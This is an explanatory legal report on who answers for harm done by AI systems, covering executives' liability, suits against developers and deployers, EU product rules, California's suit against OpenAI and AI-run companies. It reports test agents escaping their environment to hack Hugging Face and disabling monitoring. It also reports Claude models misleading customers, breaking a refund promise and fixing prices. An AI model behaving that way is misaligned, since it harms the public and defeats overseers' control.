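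A similar California bill for AI, SB 1047, would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement that the developer was complying with safety rules. An early version would have made false statements perjury. Legislators removed the criminal penalties, but the governor still vetoed the bill in 2024.

Abbott and Sarch's idea of a designated person for each AI system resembles the British banking rules. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a bill that would have required businesses using AI to appoint an AI officer, but left any penalties to later regulations. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already lets the regulator require some internet companies to name a senior manager responsible for answering its demands for information. That manager can go to prison for up to two years if the company fails to answer truthfully and the manager did not take reasonable steps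 to prevent it.

| Measure | Example | Status | Penalty for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed safety statement | SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | No criminal penalty in the final version |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | None; the developer pays up to $1 million |
| AI officer in every business that uses AI | Lord Holmes's bill, Britain | Proposed in 2023 and again in 2025 | Left to later regulations |
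| Named manager for information requests | Online Safety Act, Britain | In force for the services it covers | Up to two years in prison |
| Crime of making chatbots that endanger minors | GUARD Act, United States | Introduced in the Senate in October 2025 | Fine of up to $100,000 |

The GUARD Act would apply to anyone who knowingly or recklessly offers a chatbot that encourages minors to engage in sexual conduct, or that promotes suicide or violence. It is already a federal crime to lie to a federal agency about something important, and the penalty is up to five years in prison. An AI executive who hid a failed safety test from a federal regulator could face that charge.

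### Would it make companies more careful?

The best argument for personal liability is that prison frightens people who can afford any fine, so the deterrence trap does not apply to them in the same way. Suppose an executive will earn a $2 million bonus if her company launches a model before its rival does, and skipping a safety test gives her a 5% chance of conviction. Prison deters her if she would pay more than $40 million to avoid the sentence ($2 million divided by 5%). Many executives would value several years of freedom at more than that. If the chance were 0.1%, the threshold would be $2 billion, and even a long sentence might not deter her. Catching more offenders is therefore as important as punishing them harshly.

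A company can discipline its own managers, but A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in 1993 that this power is limited, because the worst the company can usually do is dismiss someone and try to recover what little they own. The company also has no incentive to discipline a manager who took a risk on its behalf.

Scapegoating is a serious problem. After the 737 Max crashes, prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who had dealt with the regulator about training. A jury acquitted him in 2022. The safety driver in Uber's test car had even less control over the company's decisions. Naming the responsible executive in advance should help, but only if that person has the authority to stop a launch. Otherwise a company could give the title to someone it is willing to lose. Requiring an executive to sign a statement has a similar weakness, because she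 will probably demand signatures from everyone below her.

Personal liability can also make executives too cautious. An executive who delays a cancer-detection program avoids any risk of prosecution, but the patients whose tumours it would have found are harmed by the delay. Some talented people may refuse senior jobs or work in a country with weaker rules. Evidence from the British banking regime is slightly reassuring. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators that enforce the regime, about 95% of firms said that it had improved individuals' behaviour, although firms may hesitate to criticise a regulator's rules when answering that regulator. Regulators have also imposed few penalties under the regime, so we can learn little from it about how executives would respond to a real chance of prison.

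It would be unfair to imprison someone for an act of an AI system that nobody could have predicted. The defence in *Park* might not help, because an executive always has the power to keep a system switched off. If courts took that literally, an executive would risk prison by deploying any AI system. A negligence standard is fairer, and so is a specific duty that an executive can carry out without predicting what the system will do. The cold-storage company's chief executive could have found out whether the program controlled the alarm and whether anyone was reading the logs, without knowing which reading the program would dismiss. Likewise, an executive can certify that the company ran the tests it described and reported all the results, even though nobody can honestly certify that a frontier model is safe in every situation.

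## When do developers and deployers pay for harm done by their AI?

Most civil claims do not require a guilty mind, so they cover harm that criminal law does not. But the victim must bring the case herself, pay for experts and prove her claim largely from documents the defendants hold.

### Suing the cold-storage company

The neighbours would first sue for negligence. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injuries. A company that keeps a toxic gas beside people's houses obviously owes them that duty. The company's lack of care is nearly as clear, since it did not follow the manual or keep reading the logs.

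Causation is harder to prove. If the program had dismissed a dozen gas readings over the previous months, anyone reading the logs would have noticed and could have fixed it. If it had never done so before, a manager who read the logs every morning would have found out too late. The neighbours would then have to rely on the original decision to connect the program to the alarm. That is probably enough, because an alarm that the program could not switch off would have woken somebody.

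A negligence claim against the careful version of the company, with its daily log checks and independent tests, would probably fail because the company took reasonable care. If a careless night manager, rather than software, had switched the alarm off, the company would have had to pay for his negligence, however good its other managers were. Vicarious liability requires a tort by an employee or agent, and a program cannot commit one. Replacing the night manager with software can therefore reduce a company's civil as well as criminal liability.

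Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the judges did not make him prove what had gone wrong. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says a court can likewise infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the software's data. The inference is sound when such accidents seldom happen to careful people. That is true of falling barrels, but even well-tested AI systems sometimes make bizarre mistakes.

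### Suing the developer

The neighbours need compensation from the developer because the cold-storage company has only $10 million. They would sue for negligence, arguing that a careful developer would have stopped the program from switching off gas alarms. The developer would reply that the customer's decision to ignore its warning was the real cause. American courts often reject that argument when the misuse was foreseeable, and this developer evidently foresaw unsupervised use because it warned against it.

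Under strict product liability, the neighbours would not have to prove carelessness. A company that sells a defective product is liable to anyone the defect injures, including bystanders. The defect can be a manufacturing fault in one item, an unsafe design, or a missing or inadequate warning. In most states, a victim who claims a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the harm. In California, she can instead show that the design caused her injury, and the seller must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

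For the ammonia leak, the alternative design is simply a block on gas alarms that sits outside the AI model. The neighbours would have far more trouble if they had to find the defect in the model's own judgment. The National Law Review notes that a language model's output usually can't be traced to a specific piece of programming, although the traditional tests assume it can. An expert would have to show that different training would have produced the right decision that night, and the developer may have replaced the model several times before the trial.

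Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The settlement prevented an appeal. Developers may also raise a free speech defence if a model's words caused the harm. Strict product liability would not apply to the cold-storage company, because it used the program but did not sell it.

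A jury has ordered a developer to pay for an accident in which a human user was plainly careless. In 2019 a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires supervision, bent down to find his dropped phone. The car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. In August 2025 a federal jury put a third of the blame on Tesla, finding that the design was defective and the warnings were inadequate. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Tesla contested the verdict.

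The amount a developer pays depends on how courts divide damages among defendants, as well as on who is found liable. Suppose a jury assigns 80% of the blame for the $80 million of harm to the cold-storage company, which has only $10 million, and 20% to the developer. In states with joint and several liability, the developer must cover whatever the cold-storage company cannot, so it pays $70 million. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, such as Florida, the developer pays $16 million. The neighbours then receive $26 million in total, because the cold-storage company can pay only $10 million of the $64 million it owes.

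| Claim | Against | What the neighbours must prove | Where it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Deployer | Carelessness that caused the leak | The company took reasonable care and the program failed anyway |
| Negligence | Developer | Careless design, testing or warnings that caused the leak | The jury blames only the deployer, which ignored the manual |
| Strict product liability | Developer | A defect that caused the leak | The court decides software is not a product, or nobody can show a safer design |
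| Vicarious liability | Either | A wrong by an employee in the course of the job | Only the program went wrong |

### Blaming the chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to said the opposite, and the airline refused him the cheaper fare. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

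In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check one page of the site against another, and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

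The decision does not bind any other court, and Air Canada submitted little evidence. The airline's argument would also have failed even if the chatbot had been a separate legal entity. The chatbot would still have been answering customers' questions as the airline's representative, and a principal is normally liable for what its representatives tell customers on its behalf.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the vendor tried to avoid responsibility. Workday sells software that screens job applications for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and never been hired. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and the company replied that it was not the employer.

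American discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Lin held that Workday could be such an agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the traditional employer's job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin wrote that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers would "potentially gut" the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

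The agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, not its program, so the case fits the ordinary rule that software cannot be an agent. Mobley also has an advantage over the ammonia victims, because discrimination law can make a defendant liable for a practice that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage even if nobody intended it. A court therefore doesn't have to attribute intent to the program. The ruling interprets employment statutes and would not automatically help someone suing in tort.

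California has gone further with AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. It can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The cold-storage company, for example, could not defend itself by saying that its program acted autonomously. But AB 316 creates no new claim, so if the company had been careful, its neighbours would still have no proof of negligence.

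### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes much further on proof. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes on a disk or runs in the cloud. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Liability is strict, but a victim still has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them.

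Suppose the cold-storage warehouse were in Rotterdam and the program had gone on sale in 2027. The neighbours would first have to present enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court would presume that the program was defective if the developer refused, if the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use. If the technology made proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the neighbours would only have to show that a defect, or its link to the leak, was likely. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

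A developer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence rarely applies to carmakers, but AI developers may rely on it more often because they often say that nobody fully understands their models. Countries can disallow the defence for some or all products.

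Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. An injured neighbour could recover for her wounds, lost earnings and ruined furniture, but a bakery company next door would have to sue under ordinary national law. Hugging Face, also a company, could not use the directive either. The directive also excludes discrimination and purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Mobley or Moffatt. It does not normally make a deployer liable unless the deployer has substantially modified the product.

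In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Critics thought that the Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act already did enough. As a result, each of the 27 member states has its own rules for suing a company that uses an AI system, although the rules for suing the company that made the system are fairly uniform across the EU.

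### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to KQED, the models involved had instructions to hack but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers. Once out, they used stolen passwords or keys and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents working together, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The data the agents took seems to have been fairly harmless. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) describes it as answers to a hacking test.

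Other states had acted first. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of a group of states. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts their number at 15. More than a dozen attorneys general also asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. California began a formal investigation, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that the state sent its own subpoena at the end of September. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

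#### The claims

The lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and makes two claims. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, the state says OpenAI endangered and misled the public. The company had promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI has since told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

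The claim that OpenAI misled people looks like the stronger part of the complaint, because a court can compare what the company promised with what it did without deciding how safe AI testing ought to be. The complaint is less precise about what OpenAI knew. The state will need internal documents to show whether the company knew about the danger and ignored warning signs, or carelessly missed them.

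The second claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with something the public shares, such as a road or a river. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. California's courts accepted it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in 2021 against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. A nuisance claim suits a danger that is still present. The state alleges that OpenAI's next loss of control could put almost anything connected to a computer network at risk. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could disable its monitoring. OpenAI will probably reply that it has already fixed what went wrong in July.

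Bonta also anticipated that OpenAI might blame its models, though its public response did not. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying at his press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." AB 316 is consistent with that position.

#### The remedies

The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. Boone reports that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. Those profits will be hard to calculate because nobody was paying for the July tests. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not mention damages. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for its losses.

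That claim would be hard to win. The civil part of the federal hacking statute raises the same question of intent as the criminal part, and American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages to someone who has lost only money. A claim by the state avoids both problems, since Bonta does not have to prove that any particular victim lost anything.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. In August it had promised more isolated test environments, less internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' written reasoning, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging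 Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the company also said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems. The company does not appear to have answered the complaint in court by early December.

Other labs' failures do not excuse OpenAI's, but Pusateri has a point about the remedy, because an order that slowed one developer might help its rivals. Four non-profit groups have tried to avoid this problem by suing five developers together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the same court a few days before Bonta's, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and asks only for an injunction. Another non-profit had sued OpenAI alone in September, arguing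 that the company knew its agents were "running amok", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Unlike the state, private groups suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property themselves, although California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging.

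#### The restructuring agreement

Bonta already had a say in how OpenAI manages safety. The company began as a non-profit, and in October 2025 he and Delaware's attorney general allowed it to restructure its business as a for-profit company in return for commitments. The non-profit foundation's safety and security committee reviews the company's models and can stop a release. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the agreement as binding.

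The lawsuit nevertheless relies on unfair competition and nuisance rather than breach of the agreement. This may be because the committee's clearest power is over releases, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

### Penalties and company size

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If the judge counted misleading statements by the number of people who saw them, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted items such as individual brochures as separate violations.

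Laws written specifically for advanced AI set low maximum penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to its securities filing.

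New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Under the version legislators first passed, a developer could have owed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated amendments that cut these amounts to $1 million and $3 million.

| Law | Maximum penalty | As a share of $17 billion in quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | 0.006% |
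| RAISE Act, New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.006% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.018% |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | About 12%, if revenue stayed level for a year |

Under Coffee's formula, a $1 million fine with a 10% chance of being caught deters only violations that save less than $100,000. It would do little to deter a developer that could save $50 million by skipping a test it had promised to run. Fines for several violations at once would add up, but at the same chance of detection it would take 500 violations for the expected fines to equal the saving.

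The definitions can matter more than the amounts. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. KQED described the break-in as having slipped past the state's AI law. SB 53 is probably more useful for the documents it makes developers publish, because a state that wants to prove a company broke its safety promises, as Bonta does, needs those promises in writing.

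### Should AI developers be strictly liable?

Porcaro would treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, like blasting, which would make developers strictly liable. If courts applied the rule to deployers as well, the cold-storage company would be liable even though it was careful. American courts reserve strict liability of this kind for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

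Courts might refuse to impose strict liability if negligence law can deal with the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The federal appeals court rejected strict liability for the company that had shipped it, because the leak resulted from somebody's carelessness, which negligence law covered. The same reasoning would defeat a strict liability claim over the ammonia alarm, which a simple block would have protected. The reasoning is weaker for a frontier model whose makers cannot reliably prevent it from breaking into other computers. But if AI agents become as common as lorries, courts may still reject strict liability because the agents are in common use.

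### Paying in advance for a catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, supports strict liability for the most dangerous systems but thinks it is not enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that when a developer's carelessness causes an accident it can pay for, the developer should also pay for the risk that the same kind of carelessness could cause a disaster too large to compensate.

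Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe, *U* the part of its harm that the developer could never pay, and *s* the chance of a smaller accident from the same cause. The punitive damages for the smaller accident should then be

*q* × *U* / *s*

In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 0.1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. At least $9 trillion of that would go unpaid, an expected loss to other people of $9 billion. If the same weakness has a 10% chance of first causing a small outbreak that does $100 million of harm, punitive damages of $90 billion for it would make the developer face the full expected cost (10% of $90 billion is $9 billion). The developer would then have a reason to fix the weakness before either event.

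American law does not allow anything close to this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, though Weil wants to relax that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. For the small outbreak, nine times is $900 million, a hundredth of the award under Weil's formula. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have done, which gives Weil's supporters an argument. But it has also held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not in the case.

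A bigger difficulty is that the damages depend on uncertain estimates. If one expert puts the chance of the epidemic at 0.1% and another at 0.001%, the damages would be $90 billion by the first estimate and $900 million by the second, and a jury has no good way to choose between them. The method also works only if a smaller accident happens first. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, there would be no earlier case in which a court could award damages for the risk. Developers would also have a strong reason not only to prevent small accidents, as intended, but to hide them.

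The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, since it did little damage but suggested that something much worse could happen. Ordinary compensation might be no more than the cost of cleaning up some servers. Under his rule, a jury would estimate how likely the same failures were to lead to an attack on a hospital or a power grid, and OpenAI would pay for that risk as well. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, but it would have limits. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

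### Bills for and against liability

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would settle the argument about whether software is a product by declaring AI systems to be products. Victims, states and the federal government could then sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises. A deployer could be liable if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it, and developers could not use their contracts to escape liability. Opponents in the technology industry expect many lawsuits and say large companies would survive them more easily than small ones. The bill would give the ammonia victims little recourse against a deployer that was merely careless, so they would still need state negligence law.

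Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. A developer that publishes its system's specifications and known limits would be immune from most civil claims over errors, but not from claims of recklessness or fraud. The argument for immunity is that a doctor who knows a program's weaknesses is in the best position to catch its mistakes. But a patient harmed by a badly made program may have nobody to sue except the doctor, even if the doctor behaved reasonably.

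An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. To qualify, a developer must publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
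|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, Congress | Make developers liable under federal product liability law | Introduced in September 2025; does not appear to have passed either chamber |
| RISE Act, Congress | Protect developers whose systems professionals use | Introduced in June 2025; does not appear to have passed either chamber |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Protect developers from liability for very large harms | Introduced in 2026; does not appear to have become law |

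The two federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Barmann notes that a broader federal bill on AI regulation has not yet passed either, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer whose carelessness injured 99 people could owe them all compensation, but if it injured 100, it might owe nothing. Limited liability already gives developers too little reason to take care to avoid very large harms. The bill would charge developers nothing for these risks, whereas Weil would charge them extra.

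## Can a company be run by AI with no human in charge?

The cold-storage company gave AI one job and still had directors, managers and shareholders. An AI-operated firm, in which AI makes most of the business decisions, could have far fewer people in charge, or none.

In most countries today, a company can lawfully let AI run its warehouses completely while human directors set the AI's instructions, read its reports and can overrule it. If the company had one human director who signed whatever the AI decided, a registry would accept it, but the director would probably be breaching her duties. Delaware and Britain do not allow an ordinary company to have neither a human owner nor a human director, although one American law professor thinks a different kind of company makes this possible.

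### The human on the board

Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be "a natural person". In Britain, at least one director must be a human aged 16 or over, though other companies can hold the remaining seats. Since November 2025, new British directors have also had to prove their identity, which a program cannot do.

Neither place requires human shareholders. One company can own all the shares of another, and a non-profit such as the OpenAI Foundation has no owners at all. A company without human directors, however, would be new.

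A rule requiring a human director is hard to enforce. If a British company's only director dies or resigns, the company continues to exist. The government can order it to appoint someone else, but software that places orders and pays bills will keep running in the meantime. The contracts it makes may well be valid, too. Nearly every American state has a statute under which programs can make a contract even if no human reviews it.

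### The director who only signs

Directors may delegate a great deal of work, but they have to understand the business and monitor it. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), New Jersey's supreme court held the estate of Lillian Pritchard, a director of a family insurance brokerage, liable for about $10 million. Her sons had taken millions of dollars of clients' money out of the company and called the payments loans. She never read the accounts, which would have shown what they were doing. A director who never looks at what her company's AI is doing would be in much the same position.

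British law also requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a director who has promised always to follow the AI is in breach from the start. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, but the statute refers to a "person" with expertise, so a director who relied on a program might have to show that she was relying on the people who supplied or tested it.

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. The algorithm had no legal vote, but the human directors agreed not to invest without its approval. This is much safer than letting the algorithm decide alone, because either the directors or the algorithm could stop a bad investment.

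The bigger problem is that it is easy to find someone who will sign as a director without running the company. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, signed papers as directors of companies they knew almost nothing about. An English judge disqualified one man who had been a director of more than a thousand. AI-operated firms could create a similar trade. The person signing might have no savings for victims to claim, and might know too little about the company to be guilty of a crime.

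British law treats anyone whose instructions the directors usually follow as a "shadow director", who owes many of the same duties. A program cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person, but whoever writes its instructions might be one.

### What happened when AI ran a business

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and asked human helpers to do the physical work. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop lost money. By the end of the year, newer models with better tools were mostly making a profit.

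The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar AI-run machine in its newsroom in December 2025 and lost more than $1,000. One reporter sent the AI a forged document describing the business as a Delaware company devoted to fun, along with minutes of a board meeting that never happened. The AI accepted both and gave its goods away. A firm with no human in charge would have nobody who could confirm whether the board had met.

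An AI competent enough to run a business profitably may still do so by dishonest or illegal means. In February 2026 Andon Labs put Claude Opus 4.6 in charge of a simulated vending business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It made more money than earlier models, partly by promising a customer a refund that it then decided not to send, and by agreeing prices with competitors, which could send a human manager of a real business to prison.

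These were tiny businesses, and AI models have become much more capable since, so the trials are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what AI cannot do.

### Bayern's company without members

Bayern, the law professor who thinks a company can do without human beings, relies on the American limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, do not owe its debts. They can also run it almost as they like, under a contract called an operating agreement, and need not have a board. He sets out four steps:

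1. A human being forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement says that the LLC will act as a particular AI system decides.
4. She withdraws, and nobody takes her place.

The AI would not be a legal person, but it would control one, the LLC. If the AI decided to rent a warehouse, the LLC would be the tenant, and it could sue if the tenant next door flooded the warehouse.

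The last step is difficult because, under the uniform LLC act, a model statute that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern concludes that the agreement can let the LLC continue without members indefinitely. As an alternative, he suggests having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member.

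Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of autonomous systems, objects that the LLC statutes do not let an AI run a company that has no members. The wording gives him considerable support. The uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is odd for one to govern a company that will never have members again. The 90 days a company may go without members seem meant to give a dead owner's family time to find a replacement. A judge who considered the legislature's purpose would probably agree with Scherer.

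A judge will only consider the question if somebody sues, however. Delaware's registry does not ask who an LLC's members are, so a company could lose its last member without any official noticing. Banks and the tax authority are more of an obstacle, since they normally ask for the name of a human who controls the business. The founder could give her own name and then leave, or the AI could avoid banks by keeping the company's money in cryptocurrency.

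### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki, who wants to abolish limited liability for torts, took Bayern's idea seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human competitors would be greatest. The police can threaten a human criminal with prison or persuade him to testify against his associates, but an algorithm cannot be imprisoned and can move its assets into a new company whenever the police are close to catching it.

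LoPucki also doubted that governments would stop this. American states compete for registration fees, and a state that demands too much information loses business to one that does not. Congress passed a law in 2021 that would have made most small companies report the human beings who own or control them, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

An AI system can commit crimes without owning a company, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. But a company makes some crimes much easier because it can open accounts, sign leases and look respectable to suppliers. LoPucki's argument therefore supports checking who controls every company, including those that claim to have human owners.

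### Could an AI manager owe duties?

Managers owe the company fiduciary duties, which means they must act carefully and put its interests before their own. The legal scholar Rhee asks whether an AI manager could owe such duties and, separately, whether it could be held to them.

A court could compare an AI's decisions with those of a careful manager, but its loyalty would be harder to judge. An AI has no relatives to favour, but it might favour its developer, for example by buying more of the developer's services than the company needs. If the same model also ran one of the company's suppliers, it would be negotiating with a copy of itself. A legislature could write rules for both situations.

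Holding the AI to its duties is much harder, because it has no money to pay damages and cannot be sued, as it is not a legal person. Bayern's company would also have no members to complain about a breach. Creditors could not sue in their place in Delaware, where the supreme court held in *CML V v. Bax* (2011) that creditors of an insolvent LLC cannot sue its managers on its behalf. Delaware also lets an operating agreement abolish managers' fiduciary duties almost completely. Unless the law also made a human or another company answer for a breach, an AI manager's duties would be little more than a standard for how it should be designed.

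### People behind the code

Courts have already dealt with ventures that claimed to have nobody in charge. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is governed by code on a blockchain and by the holders of its tokens, which usually carry votes. Unless a DAO registers as some kind of company, its token holders may not have limited liability.

The best-known example began as bZx, a system for borrowing and trading cryptocurrency. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran it through an LLC until August 2021 and then transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Users were told that the founders could do nothing if regulators demanded compliance, because they had given everything to the community.

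The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, accused the venture of offering illegal trading, and the founders paid $250,000 to settle. The commission also sued the DAO itself, serving the papers partly through the help chat on the DAO's website. A federal judge in California accepted that the DAO was an association that could be sued. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut its website.

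Users brought their own claim in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* after a thief tricked one of the developers in November 2021 and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. In 2023 another federal judge let a negligence claim go ahead against the founders and two investment firms. The users had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership and that these token holders were partners, who could each be liable for all of its debts.

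A judge reached a similar conclusion in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). An investor who had lost money on tokens issued by Lido, a cryptocurrency service, sued the DAO and four investment firms that held its tokens. Lido argued that it was not a legal entity. The judge ruled that the investor had plausibly described a general partnership and let him sue three of the firms as partners, because they had allegedly helped to run it. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, whose role was unclear.

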